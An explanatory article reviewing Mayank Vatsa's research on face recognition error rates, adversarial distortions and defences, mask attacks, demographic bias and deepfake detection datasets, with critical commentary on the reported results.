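# Mayank Vatsa on adversarial robustness, deepfakes and bias in face recognition

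## Vatsa's position on trustworthy AI, and how face recognition is tested

Mayank Vatsa is a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Jodhpur who studies face recognition, mostly how it goes wrong. Face recognition software compares images of faces to work out who someone is. It is used to unlock phones, by some airports at the gate, and by police forces to look for suspects. Vatsa writes nearly all his papers with Richa Singh, also a professor at IIT Jodhpur, and their students. They study how the software behaves when someone tries to fool it, and whether it works equally well for different groups of people. They also work on detecting deepfakes, which are images, videos or sound recordings that a generative model has made or altered to pass for real.

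Vatsa took a master's degree and a doctorate in computer science at West Virginia University and later taught at IIIT-Delhi, a technical university. An older profile on the research platform Synapse, *Mayank Vatsa*, lists him as an associate professor there. By 2020 he and Singh listed both IIIT-Delhi and IIT Jodhpur as affiliations on their papers, and he is now a professor at Jodhpur. The two have published together since at least 2009, when they wrote with Afzel Noore about faces changed by disguise and by plastic surgery. According to InterAcademy Partnership's biography, *Mayank Vatsa*, he was vice president for publications of the Biometrics Council of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, from 2015 to 2018. In that post he led the effort to start the journal *IEEE Transactions on Biometrics, Behavior, and Identity Science*, and he is now its co-editor-in-chief.

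Vatsa also served on a subcommittee on standards for face, fingerprint and iris data at UIDAI, the authority that issues India's Aadhaar national identity number. His IIT Jodhpur staff page, *Mayank Vatsa*, also lists contributions to DigiYatra, which lets air passengers pass through airports by face scan, and to "Responsible AI for All", a policy of the government think tank NITI Aayog, but doesn't describe them. Readers of his research on how face recognition systems fail may want to know that he has also helped write standards for them.

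### What the error rates mean

Many results in this field concern face verification, deciding whether two face images show the same person. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, often a few hundred of them. The software then compares the two lists and computes a score for how similar the faces are. It accepts the pair as the same person if the score reaches a threshold and rejects the pair otherwise.

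To test a system, researchers take pairs of images for which they already know the right answer, and count. For a threshold t:

- false accept rate, FAR(t) = different-person pairs that score t or more ÷ all different-person pairs
- genuine accept rate, GAR(t) = same-person pairs that score t or more ÷ all same-person pairs

A higher threshold lowers both the GAR and the FAR, so an operator who wants to accept fewer impostors has to turn away more of the right people. A GAR therefore means little unless the testers also state the FAR at the same threshold. In a test with 100,000 different-person comparisons, a system wrongly accepts 1,000 at a FAR of 1% and ten at 0.01%. A police search of one photograph against a gallery of 100,000 strangers involves the same number of comparisons, so at a FAR of 1% it would return about 1,000 wrong people.

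Face recognition systems that do well at lenient settings can do badly at strict ones. *On the Robustness of Face Recognition Algorithms Against Attacks and Bias* (Singh, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020), a survey that Vatsa co-wrote, describes a 2019 competition on disguised faces in which the best teams did well when the organizers tolerated some false accepts. With no false accepts allowed, the entries recognized fewer than 10% of the genuine pairs. (The survey uses the term "true acceptance rate" for GAR.) A FAR of zero is an extreme setting because the threshold has to sit above the highest-scoring pair of strangers in the whole test, so a single pair of lookalikes can sharply lower the GAR. But according to the survey, highly secure sites use settings of this kind.

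Papers on deepfake detection often use two other measures that don't require choosing a threshold. A detector gives each image or video a score for how likely it is to be fake. The area under the curve (AUC) is the area beneath a plot of the share of fakes caught against the share of real items wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold. It equals the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the share of real items wrongly flagged equals the share of fakes missed. A lower EER is better. If a detector wrongly flags 4% of real videos and misses 4% of fakes at the same threshold, its EER is 4%.

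AUC and EER are useful for comparing detectors, but neither shows how well a detector works at a threshold fixed in advance. On a new dataset, a detector can rank fakes above real videos almost perfectly, and so have a high AUC, even though all its scores have shifted upwards. Anyone who kept the old threshold would then flag many real videos. For EER, the tester uses the correct labels to find the threshold that balances the two error rates, and a user in the field doesn't have those labels.

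An average error rate can also hide differences between groups. If two groups contribute equal numbers of different-person pairs, and the software wrongly accepts 0.2% of the pairs in one group and 1.8% in the other, the overall FAR is 1%, but people in the second group face nine times the risk of a false match. Researchers measure demographic bias as a difference in error rates between groups defined by race, sex, skin tone or age, so they need a test set labelled with those groups.

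### Attacks and bias as one weakness

Vatsa and his co-authors explain their view of these failures most clearly in their 2020 survey. They define robustness as an algorithm's ability to handle variation in its input, and they distinguish variation introduced by an adversary from variation that arises without any intent to fool the algorithm.

They divide attacks into changes to the face and changes to the picture. A physical attack happens before the camera takes the image. The attacker may hold up a printed photograph or wear a silicone mask, which is known as a presentation attack, or may use make-up, a disguise or even surgery. A digital attack alters the image afterwards. One kind is the adversarial perturbation, a change, often hard to see, that is computed to make the model give a wrong answer. Another is morphing, which blends two people's faces into one picture. The attacker may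 want to pass for someone else, which requires a different-person pair to score above the threshold, or to avoid recognition, which requires a same-person pair to score below it.

Unintentional variation includes a scarf worn against the cold, surgery to treat a disease, and differences of ethnicity and gender among the people whose faces the system processes. It produces the same two errors. Several items appear on both of the survey's lists, which is probably the best reason to treat the lists together. For example, a person may wear sunglasses as a disguise or for ordinary reasons, but the software receives the same image either way.

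Singh and colleagues explain the shared weakness with a drawing. A model has learned to tell three people apart, and boundaries separate the regions that represent them. Some points lie in gaps between the regions, where the training images gave the model little guidance. An attacker can search for such a point, and an ordinary face that differs from those in the training data may land on one by accident. Singh and colleagues conclude that models which do very well on "seen" distributions perform poorly on variation absent from their training data, and that this weakness is open to attackers and "can unintentionally yield biased decisions".

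The argument fits at least part of the evidence on bias. The survey draws on an earlier study by Nagpal, Singh and Vatsa, among others, in which recognition models generalized poorly, losing accuracy on people of a race or age group that their training had not covered. The argument also fits software that detects presentation attacks, such as masks or printed photographs. According to the survey, a detector may work perfectly on the database and type of attack it was trained on and then fail on a new one.

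Adversarial perturbations are a harder case, because the altered image can look identical to one that the model handles correctly, and the person in it can belong to the group that dominates the training data. Collecting more varied faces would be the natural remedy for bias against underrepresented groups, but it might do little against adversarial perturbations. A group can also suffer more errors when it is well represented in the training set, for instance because the images of its members are poorer. So "unlike the training data" may cover several mechanisms that need different remedies. The authors seem aware of this, since they say researchers should put more effort into understanding why adversarial examples exist.

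The survey also contains no experiment that tests the link. It collects studies of attacks and studies of bias and proposes that they belong together. A direct test would measure how easily attacks fool each of many face recognition models and how far each model's error rates differ between groups, then check whether the two are correlated. Another test would make a model more robust to attack and check whether the gap between groups narrows.

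Vatsa and his co-authors implicitly ask for something close to such a test. They want a measure of an algorithm's robustness that would also indicate whether it will behave in a biased way, which could work only if robustness and bias are connected. They also want stronger defences, and new databases and test procedures that look for the weak points of face recognition algorithms. The usual benchmark samples ordinary faces and reports an average. A good average can hide either vulnerability to attacks or bias, so the new tests would be worth having even if the two problems have separate causes.

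Singh, Vatsa and Nalini Ratha list six matters that AI developers need to deal with to earn public trust in *Trustworthy AI* (2020), a proposal for a conference tutorial. These are bias and fairness, the ability to explain decisions, resistance to adversarial attack, privacy and security, "decent" behaviour, and attribution, which means crediting data sources and being open about where a model came from. They also complain that systems come without a statement of the conditions under which they can guarantee a given level of performance. For face recognition, such a statement would give the GAR and FAR, along with the population and the kinds of attack for which those figures hold. The proposal lists bias and attacks separately, so the group seems to treat the idea that they are one problem as a working hypothesis.

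### Public statements and government projects

Outside the papers, dated statements by Vatsa on deepfakes, face recognition or Indian AI policy are scarce. One comes from October 2024, when the government's IndiaAI programme and Meta announced a centre for generative AI at IIT Jodhpur, as Digital India's *IndiaAI at MeitY & Meta collaborates to advance Open Source AI Innovation* (2024) records. The centre is called Srijan, or "creation". TelecomTalk's *IndiaAI and Meta Partner to Advance Open-Source AI Innovation* reports Vatsa as saying that it would be a leading centre for research on generative AI in India, with attention to ethical and responsible use. Meta committed to donate up to 750 lakh rupees (75 million) over three years, according to The Statesman's *IIT Jodhpur to host India's Centre of Excellence for Generative AI*. In this remark, Vatsa describes an ambition for a new institute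 and does not address policy questions such as whether the police should use face recognition or what the law should require of people who make deepfakes.

Singh has spoken in public at more length, and those views are Singh's own. Keerthivas (2025) reports in *Shadows and Light* that Singh told a science evening in Chennai that AI models from other countries do poorly on Indian data. Singh gave the example of deepfake detectors that struggle with Indian voices because their training recordings come mostly from the West. Singh also said that after the 2023 train collision in Odisha, the group's face recognition models matched over 120 unclaimed bodies, many with facial injuries, to photographs in a database of identity documents within 18 hours. Keerthivas does not mention how many of those matches were correct, which depends heavily on the false accept rate when the database is large.

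IIT Jodhpur also holds two projects under the IndiaAI Mission, the government's national AI programme. The earlier one concerns machine unlearning, or removing the influence of part of the training data from a trained model. The government picked eight proposals from over 2,000, according to News On AIR (2024). An annexure from the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, lists IIT Jodhpur's project as "Machine Unlearning in Generative Foundation Models" and describes its aim as targeted unlearning with little harm to the model's overall performance. The annexure names the institute but no individual. Vatsa co-authored two unlearning papers from March 2025 that acknowledge support from the IndiaAI Mission, which shows he was involved in this kind of research but doesn't establish who leads the project.

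Both papers study models that generate images from text prompts, and both address how making a model forget one thing damages its ability to draw everything else. In *Continual Unlearning for Foundational Text-to-Image Models without Generalization Erosion* (2025), Thakral, Glaser and colleagues removed five objects one at a time from the image generator Stable Diffusion, using a classifier after each step to check whether the model could still draw the others. In one series, the model was still supposed to know umbrellas after four removals, and the classifier recognized 86% of those it drew, compared with 99% before any removal and 29% with simple retraining. The researchers concede that an inventive prompt might still draw traces of a forgotten object out of the model. The method works on the prompts it was built around but is not guaranteed to work on others, which resembles the weakness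 in the 2020 survey.

*Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models* (2025) examines whether erasing a concept damages its close neighbours, for example whether a model that has forgotten one breed of dog can still draw similar breeds. The score is the harmonic mean of how well the model forgets the target and how well it keeps the neighbours, so it is low if either is low. The new method scored between 94 and 99 on nine targets when a classifier was the judge, but 59 when 40 people judged the same targets. It still beat the rival methods, the best of which scored 49 with the human judges, but the gap between the human and classifier scores is a reason to be cautious about automatic scoring.

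Vatsa and Singh also co-wrote *Genμ* with Thakral, Pathak and colleagues. The paper describes a public contest in unlearning and starts from the complaint that the field lacks standard benchmarks. The contest's rules, in Genμ Challenge's *About the Challenge*, include indirect and adversarial prompts in the final score, so an entry whose unlearning holds only for direct, non-adversarial prompts should do badly.

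The later government project, Saakshya, is about deepfakes. Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025) announced it on 7 October 2025 as one of five projects selected from more than 400 proposals. Its full title is "Multi-Agent, RAG-Enhanced Framework for Deepfake Detection and Governance". Multi-agent means that several AI components share the work. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents and bases its answer on them. Some components may examine a video while others look up supporting evidence or the relevant rules, but this is a guess, because the announcement includes no description of the design and no test results.

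The selected applicants are IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras, and ETV Bharat wrote that Jodhpur would lead the work. Neither account names a lead researcher, so for now the project can be credited only to the two institutes, although its subject is close to Vatsa's own. According to IANS's *Govt strengthens rules to curb AI deepfakes* (2026), a minister told parliament in July 2026 that the government had approved 13 responsible AI projects "for deepfake detection", including Saakshya. That total matches the eight projects of 2024 plus the five of 2025. If the minister counted them that way, only three are about detecting deepfakes, and the others deal with matters such as privacy, bias in health care and the auditing of algorithms.

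## Controlled experiments on attacks and defences

Years before these government projects, Vatsa and four co-authors measured how much very simple changes to a picture harm face recognition. In *Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks* (Goswami, Ratha and colleagues, 2018), they drew lines across photographs, added noise or blacked out part of the face, then counted how often the software still matched two pictures of the same person. An attacker can make these changes without knowing anything about the software. The study's systems and numbers are now out of date, but the group designed its defences around them.

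### Five simple distortions

Two of the five distortions, thin black lines across the image and noise made by flipping the bits that most affect a pixel's brightness, could be applied to any picture. The other three black out the forehead and eyebrows, the eyes, or the beard area. The researchers applied each distortion to a random half of the images in two public databases, PaSC (4,688 frontal pictures of 293 people) and MEDS (858 pictures of 518 people). They tested four deep neural networks, without retraining them, and an unnamed commercial matcher that did not use deep learning. Vatsa and Singh had helped design one of the networks, L-CSSE.

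GAR (%) at a FAR of 1% on PaSC:

| Distortion | Commercial matcher | OpenFace | VGG-Face | LightCNN | L-CSSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 39.4 | 54.3 | 60.1 | 61.2 |
| Lines | 24.3 | 10.1 | 3.2 | 24.6 | 43.1 |
| Noise | 19.1 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 29.5 | 36.9 |
| Forehead covered | 13.0 | 14.9 | 15.2 | 31.9 | 29.4 |
| Eyes covered | 0.0 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 24.4 | 39.1 |
| Beard area covered | 6.2 | 22.6 | 24.0 | 38.1 | 39.8 |

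OpenFace and the commercial matcher are the easiest to compare because they started almost level. Under lines, OpenFace fell from 39.4 to 10.1 and the commercial matcher from 40.3 to 24.3. Goswami and colleagues conclude that deep networks suffer more from lines and noise than the older kind of software. That is mostly true in percentage points, but less so relative to each system's starting score. Under lines on PaSC, the commercial matcher lost 40% of its GAR and L-CSSE lost 30%. Under noise on MEDS, the commercial matcher again lost 40% (from 24.1 to 14.5), while LightCNN lost 20% and L-CSSE only 6%. All four networks also stayed ahead of the commercial matcher on MEDS under every distortion. The results show that OpenFace and VGG-Face were fragile, but not that deep networks are fragile in general.

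On PaSC, the commercial matcher did worse than every network when the distortion covered part of the face, and it matched nobody when the eyes were covered. The researchers suspect that the small, low-resolution pictures left too little of the face for the matcher to use. On MEDS, where the pictures are better, covering the beard area barely changed the matcher's result (24.1 before, 24.8 after).

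VGG-Face recognized hardly anyone on PaSC once lines were added to the images, but the size of its fall is in some doubt. The text of the 2018 paper puts it at 28.1 points, while the table shows a fall from 54.3 to 3.2, which is 51 points. The extended journal version, *Detecting and Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Robust Face Recognition* (Goswami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019), gives a starting figure of 31.2, which fits a fall of 28 points, but a later table in the same article gives 54.3 again.

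The scoring method also matters, because the researchers report GAR at a FAR of 1% for each distorted set, so the threshold can change from one set to the next. Under noise, VGG-Face accepted only 1.3% of genuine pairs, even though about a quarter of all pairs had no distortion if the distorted and clean halves were compared together. A likely explanation is that noisy pictures of different people got high similarity scores, which raised the threshold for all pairs. An operator who kept the old threshold might have lost fewer genuine matches and accepted many more false ones. The study has no figures for that case.

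Goswami and colleagues also tried two established attacks on VGG-Face, DeepFool and universal perturbations, which make changes that are hard to see. They report that simple distortions did about as much damage. But according to the 2019 article, they computed the perturbations on ImageNet, a collection of pictures of everyday things, and then added them to faces. Perturbations computed for the face network itself would probably have done more damage, so the comparison may overstate the relative strength of the simple distortions. On MEDS, DeepFool had no effect (78.4 before, 78.8 after). The perturbations did more harm when the researchers shrank the MEDS pictures, which suggests that image quality accounts for part of the difference between the databases.

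### A detector built on layer responses

The second half of the study is about defence. A deep network processes an image in layers, each turning the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers. Goswami and colleagues reasoned that a distortion that changes the final answer must also disturb the intermediate layers, so a detector could look for the disturbance there.

They first ran 40,000 ordinary faces from another database, Multi-PIE, through the network and averaged the numbers at each layer. For a new image, they measured how far each layer's response was from its average, using the Canberra distance:

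distance = Σ |a − m| ÷ (|a| + |m|)

Here a is one number in the layer's response to the new image, m is the average at the same position, and the sum runs over every position in the layer. A response of 3 against an average of 1 adds 0.5 to the distance, and so does a response of 300 against an average of 100, so positions with large values don't dominate the sum. In the 2019 tests on MEDS, this measure beat three more common ones by at least 4.6 points of accuracy.

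VGG-Face has 20 intermediate layers, so each image yields 20 distances. The researchers used these distances to train a support vector machine, a standard classifier that finds a boundary between two classes, on 10,000 distorted and 10,000 undistorted faces.

Half the images in each test were distorted, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The detector built on VGG-Face was right at least 99.7% of the time on PaSC for every distortion, and between 84% and 87% of the time on MEDS. A version built on LightCNN scored about 92% on MEDS for four distortions but only 68% for lines. Very bright or very dark photographs caused false alarms. The distance at one well-chosen layer of VGG-Face was enough to reach 95.8% accuracy on PaSC, so these distortions evidently change that layer's output a lot.

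The people and photographs in these tests were new to the detector, but its training set contained 2,000 examples of each of the five kinds of distortion it had to find. In a harder test, reported in the 2019 article, the researchers trained the detector on every kind of distortion except one and then tested it on the one they had left out, counting their own five as a single kind. Accuracy fell to between 50.6% and 63.6%, not much better than chance.

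Goswami and colleagues still conclude that their detector generalizes better than two rival methods, which scored between 32% and 47%. But reversing the answers of a detector that is right 32% of the time would make it right 68% of the time, so beating these rivals means little.

### Switching off the disturbed filters

Rejecting every image the detector flags would also turn away genuine users, so the researchers tried to match flagged images correctly instead. Each layer of the network has many filters, each of which responds to some pattern in the image, such as an edge. The researchers compared each filter's responses to 10,000 pictures with and without distortion and added up the changes. In the layers with the largest total change, they switched off the most affected filters by setting their weights to zero, a method they call selective dropout. They also smoothed the image with a median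 filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of the pixels around it.

GAR (%) at a FAR of 1%, before and after repair:

| Network and database | Undistorted | Distorted | Repaired | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightCNN, MEDS | 89.3 | 41.6 | 61.3 | 41% |
| LightCNN, PaSC | 60.5 | 25.9 | 36.2 | 30% |
| VGG-Face, PaSC | 54.3 | 14.6 | 24.8 | 26% |
| VGG-Face, MEDS | 78.4 | 30.5 | 40.6 | 21% |

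The repair helped LightCNN on MEDS most, recovering 19.7 of the 47.7 points lost. In the other three cases it recovered about ten points, and most of the loss remained. The 2019 article adds the MBGC database, on which the repair recovered between 70% and 94% of the loss, but the distortions had caused a loss of only 8 to 13 points there.

Much of the benefit came from smoothing with the median filter. For LightCNN on MEDS, smoothing alone raised the GAR from 41.6 to 52.5, and selective dropout alone raised it to 57.4. Switching off too many filters can reduce the benefit. With VGG-Face on PaSC, switching off 10% of the filters in three layers instead of 5% lowered the repaired GAR from 24.8 to 19.3, about the same as with smoothing alone.

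The repair hardly worked against DeepFool. On PaSC, that attack lowered VGG-Face's score from 54.3 to 28.6, and the repair raised it only to 28.8. Goswami and colleagues acknowledge that the method carries over between similar distortions, such as from lines to noise, but that very different attacks need further research.

### An attacker who knows the defence

In all these tests the researchers chose the attack without reference to the defence, but a real attacker might study the detector first. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) designed new attacks to suit each of nine recent defences from a leading machine learning conference. Six of the defences failed completely and one failed in part.

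Attackers usually find an adversarial perturbation by following the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to push the model towards a mistake. The seven defences that failed had only made the gradient hard to compute. The models were still vulnerable, and Athalye and colleagues attacked them by estimating the gradient in other ways. They reduced one defence's accuracy under attack from a reported 46% to 9%. A model trained on adversarial images, a method called adversarial training, kept 47% accuracy. They argue that anyone who proposes a defence should also test it with an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the finished defence.

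One of the nine methods is fairly similar to the detector from Vatsa's group. Both measure distances between layer responses and pass them to a simple classifier, but this one compares each image with its nearest neighbours rather than with an average. Its designers had offered it as a way to study adversarial images, not as a defence. It classified 97% of the adversarial images as harmless, compared with 98% of untouched ones, although the attack had not taken the detector into account. Athalye and colleagues did not test the Canberra detector, so its failure under such an attack is an inference, though there is no obvious reason to expect it to do better.

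The 2019 journal article neither answers nor cites the critique, although the article was accepted about a year after the critique appeared. Its table of earlier work lists four of the seven defeated defences without noting that they had been defeated. The article does include the tests on unseen distortions, and it calls for defences that withstand unseen attacks. Withstanding unseen attacks is a weaker requirement than withstanding an adaptive attacker, because an unseen attack may still be easy to detect, while an adaptive attacker keeps looking for one that isn't. Singh and colleagues cite the critique in their 2020 survey when they ask for robust defences, but they don't apply it to the group's own detector, which they describe a few lines earlier.

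Defences can do better against unfamiliar attacks than the 2019 figures suggest. *FaceGuard* (2020) describes a defence that generates varied attacks during training instead of relying on a fixed set of examples. On three databases, it detected six unseen types of attack with over 98% accuracy. It also raised the GAR of ArcFace, a widely used network, from 34% to 77% at a FAR of 0.1%, which is ten times stricter than the setting in the 2018 study. Varied training attacks seem to help a good deal, though an attacker who knows the defence would be a harder test for this one too.

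### Masks and printed photographs

Someone at an airport gate can't normally edit the picture after the camera has taken it, so the practical option is a presentation attack. Vatsa's group has worked on these for as long as it has worked on digital attacks. According to Singh and colleagues, a 2017 study co-written by Vatsa assembled the first database of silicone mask attacks, which contains 130 online videos of people with and without masks. The researchers also built a detector whose error rate was 6% lower than that of the best existing method on familiar data and at least 17% lower on unfamiliar data. Because these figures are comparisons with another method, they don't show how many masks the detector missed.

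In another 2017 study, the group filmed people in latex and hard resin masks of celebrities, using visible light, near-infrared and thermal cameras. A commercial face recognition system did worse on the mask videos. Detectors found the masks most easily in thermal images, perhaps because a mask hides the warmth of the skin, and least easily in near-infrared, which is a problem for systems that work in infrared at night. The group later showed that an intruder who can tamper with the detector's software can make a fake face register as real.

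According to the survey, faces that the group had morphed with Snapchat also got past a commercial system and the iPhone's face unlock. All of this work dates from 2020 or earlier, so it is weak evidence about the cameras and detectors in use today.

### Newer face recognition systems

*OODFace* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), by another group, is the nearest thing to a modern rerun of the 2018 experiment. It tested 19 face recognition networks and three commercial services on 6,000 pairs of faces, with 20 kinds of image damage at five strengths. On clean pictures, every network was right more than 98% of the time. With salt-and-pepper noise, which scatters black and white dots over the image, accuracy fell to between 60% and 89%, where guessing would give about 50%. One of the newest networks, TopoFR, fell from 99.8% to 70.7%. Random blocks over the face did far less harm, and four of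 the strongest networks stayed above 97%. These figures are accuracies on an easier database, so they aren't comparable with the GAR figures from 2018. But noise is still a problem for networks that now cope well with a partly covered face.

The commercial services mostly failed differently, by refusing to answer. They found no usable face in 30% to 40% of pictures with random blocks and in 86% to 100% of those with salt-and-pepper noise. When they accepted pictures with blocks, two of the three services were right about 98% of the time and the third 87%. Kang and colleagues count refusals as errors and call the failures catastrophic. That may be fair when a refusal locks someone out of a bank account, but when the aim is to keep impostors out of a building, refusing is safer than letting in the wrong person. In the 2018 study, also, only about 60% of the distorted faces got past a standard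 face detector, so a system with that check would never have compared the rest.

Recent evidence on deliberate attacks is more mixed. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (2026) still describes advanced systems as susceptible, but it reviews published work and adds no new measurements. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025), a new attack succeeded against one face recognition model that was meant to be robust, while other models with adversarial training resisted it. Such training may not help with ordinary image damage, however. Kang and colleagues also tested ten networks with defences against adversarial attack and found only limited gains on noisy or damaged pictures.

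Vatsa's group returned to the subject in August 2025 with *TAIGen* (Roy, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which uses a diffusion model to rebuild a photograph with small changes that mislead a classifier. A diffusion model is an image generator that builds a picture by removing noise in many steps. Images made with one object recognition network fooled seven others between 62% and 98% of the time. This matters because an attacker rarely has a copy of the target system.

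For faces, they used 512 celebrity portraits to attack classifiers that judge whether a person wears glasses, is smiling, or is male or female. The attack succeeded every time. The rival attack, which combines two techniques that Athalye and colleagues had used in their critique, succeeded 92% of the time on glasses and at least 99% on the other two.

The near-perfect success comes with lower image quality. Roy and colleagues state that their images stay above 30 decibels on a standard measure of similarity to the original, where higher is better. But in a separate experiment on the gender classifier, the two versions that succeeded more than 99% of the time scored 28 and 29 decibels. The two that stayed above 30 succeeded 78% and 38% of the time.

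Roy and colleagues present the portrait experiment as an evaluation on face recognition systems, but none of the three classifiers identifies people. A gender classifier assigns one picture to one of two classes, which is a different task from face verification. Testing whether the attack works on face verification would require running the original and altered portraits through a current verification system and reporting the GAR at a fixed FAR for each.

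## Datasets that test deepfake detectors

Unlike an adversarial perturbation, which only has to fool software, a deepfake is usually meant to fool people too, so detection software has to catch what people miss. A detector is normally a neural network trained on examples labelled real or fake. Generators leave traces in their output, such as a pasted face that is slightly blurrier than its surroundings. A detector can get a near-perfect score by learning the traces of the few generators in its training set, but it may then miss most of what a new generator produces.

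Vatsa's group has worked on deepfake detection mainly by building datasets, starting several years before the government selected Saakshya. Each dataset adds material that earlier ones lacked, such as low-resolution video, Indian faces and voices, or fakes from newer generators. Other researchers can train detectors on the data, but the group's own papers mostly use it to show where existing detectors fail.

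### Low resolution and several faces

*DF-Platter* (2023), by Narayan, Agarwal and colleagues, contains 764 YouTube videos of people of Indian ethnicity and 132,496 fakes made from them with three face-swapping programs. The team made the low-resolution fakes by swapping faces in footage downloaded at low resolution, as a forger working from social media might. Earlier collections mostly got theirs by shrinking high-resolution fakes.

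Most of the videos show one person. Videos in two small extra sets show two to five people each, with two or three faces swapped. In one set, people in the same video swap faces with each other, and in the other they get the faces of Indian celebrities.

People found the fakes hard to spot. When 28 volunteers with experience in computer vision judged 200 samples, they were right 60% of the time, although they rated their confidence at 3.9 out of 5 on average.

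The researchers then trained six detectors on sharp videos of one person and tested them on four kinds of video:

| AUC | One person, sharp | One person, low resolution | Faces swapped within a video, sharp | Celebrity faces, sharp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| DSP-FWA | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Meso-Inception | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| MesoNet | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
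| Xception | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| FWA | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Every detector did worse at low resolution. The effect of several faces is less clear, because the detectors did about as well on the celebrity set as on videos of one person. Swaps within a single video seem harder to detect, perhaps because both faces share lighting and a camera. Both extra sets include fakes made with a program called FaceSwap, which the training videos lacked, so the comparison can't separate the effect of more faces from that of a new generator.

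Narayan and colleagues also report accuracy, which is misleading because most of the test material is fake. About 80% of the test frames in the one-person set are fake, so a detector that labelled every frame fake would be about 80% accurate, close to FWA's 81% on the low-resolution videos. On the set with swaps within a video, Xception's accuracy rose from 80% on the sharp videos to 90% on the low-resolution ones, while its AUC fell from 0.56 to 0.53. Nine in ten of those videos are fake, so Xception probably labelled nearly all the low-resolution ones fake.

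### ILLUSION and its four sets

The group's largest collection of images and video goes well beyond face swaps. Thakral, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *ILLUSION*, assembled 1,376,371 samples, about three quarters of them still images, with fakes from 28 generators. They divided the samples into four sets:

| Set | Contents | Samples | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Face swaps and cloned voices, based on 200 people | 689,032 | Training and testing |
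| B | Fully synthetic pictures, videos, music and faces, with real counterparts | 661,930 | Training and testing |
| C | Pictures from two commercial generators, and viral deepfake videos | 21,024 | Testing only |
| D | Speech and video from the web in 26 languages | 4,385 | Testing only |

Set A combines six face-swapping programs with seven voice generators, so a clip can have a fake face, a fake voice or both. For most of Set B, the researchers took captions from COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, and used four image generators to make a picture for each caption. The original photographs serve as the real images.

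They trained four visual detectors on Set A, Set B or both. Real and fake samples count about equally in the tests on Sets A and B, so random guessing would be right about half the time.

| Accuracy (%) | Trained on | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSP-FWA | A | 98.4 | 42.8 | 21.4 |
| F3Net | A | 85.1 | 46.8 | 34.1 |
| Xception | A | 85.1 | 49.7 | 63.3 |
| MesoInceptionNet | A | 50.5 | 50.5 | 99.1 |
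| DSP-FWA | B | 49.8 | 99.3 | 72.7 |
| F3Net | B | 49.8 | 98.1 | 71.7 |
| Xception | B | 50.2 | 97.7 | 72.5 |
| MesoInceptionNet | B | 49.5 | 75.7 | 4.5 |
| DSP-FWA | A and B | 97.2 | 99.2 | 86.3 |
| F3Net | A and B | 88.1 | 95.6 | 70.3 |
| Xception | A and B | 88.1 | 97.2 | 65.0 |
| MesoInceptionNet | A and B | 48.1 | 83.4 | 24.1 |

After training on Set A, DSP-FWA, the best detector of face swaps, was right 98.4% of the time on new people from that set but only 42.8% of the time on Set B. After training on Set B, it detected 99.5% of the synthetic media in that set but only 0.1% of the face swaps in Set A.

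Thakral and colleagues treat this as a test of "zero-day" attacks, meaning fakes from a generator that was not in the detector's training data. But the two sets differ in more than their generators. DSP-FWA detects the blur and distortion left when software resizes a face and pastes it into a picture, and a generator that draws a whole scene from a caption doesn't paste anything. Many of the pictures in Set B don't need to contain a face. The result shows that a face-swap detector is no use for synthetic scenes, but it is little evidence of how well the detector would work on a new face-swapping program. The researchers could have measured that by leaving one of the six programs out of the training set and testing on it, but they report no such test.

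Training on both sets worked well for both kinds of fake. DSP-FWA scored 97.2% on Set A and 99.2% on Set B, so one network can learn very different traces if it is trained on examples of each.

### A test set with only fakes

Set C, the paper's test of "real-world" deepfakes, contains 20,000 pictures from Midjourney, 1,000 from ArtGuru and 24 viral videos. Only the videos have circulated on social media, and there are too few to support a conclusion about deepfakes that spread there. The researchers took the prompts for the pictures from COCO, which also supplied the captions for Set B. That probably explains why detectors trained on Set B did much better on Set C than those trained on Set A. Thakral and colleagues give a similar explanation.

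Set C also has no real images, so it can't reveal false alarms. MesoInceptionNet scored 99.1% after training on Set A because it called almost everything fake, as the researchers point out. (Its figures on Set A can't all be right. The paper has it correct on 99.9% of the fakes and 88.2% of the real images, but on only 50.5% overall.)

The same problem affects a test in which the researchers added visual noise to Set C. They describe a marked loss of performance, and three of the four detectors trained on Set B did get worse, but the fourth, MesoInceptionNet, rose from 4.5% to just over 50%. Among the detectors trained on Set A, DSP-FWA rose from 21% to 59% and F3Net from 34% to 61%. The noise probably made these detectors output "fake" more often, which is always the right answer on this set.

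Thakral and colleagues conclude that detectors trained on ILLUSION do better than those trained on existing datasets on real-world fakes and fakes from unseen generators. Their results don't support this, because they didn't train any detector on another dataset for comparison. Adding Set A to Set B raised DSP-FWA's score on Set C from 72.7% to 86.3%, but lowered Xception's from 72.5% to 65.0%.

The visual detectors also use old designs, from 2017 to 2020, while many of the generators date from 2023 or later. The researchers retrained the detectors on ILLUSION, so their age matters less, but the scores don't show what the best detectors of 2025 could do.

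### Speech in many languages

The audio tests follow the same pattern. SSLModel, a detector trained on the English speech in Set A, had an EER of 0.6% on new speakers from that set and 58% on Set B, where the audio is music. After training on both sets, all four audio detectors had EERs between 2% and 7% on each set.

On the 4,160 recordings in Set D, none of the same four detectors did better than chance. Their AUCs ranged from 0.397 to 0.488, and their EERs were all above 50%.

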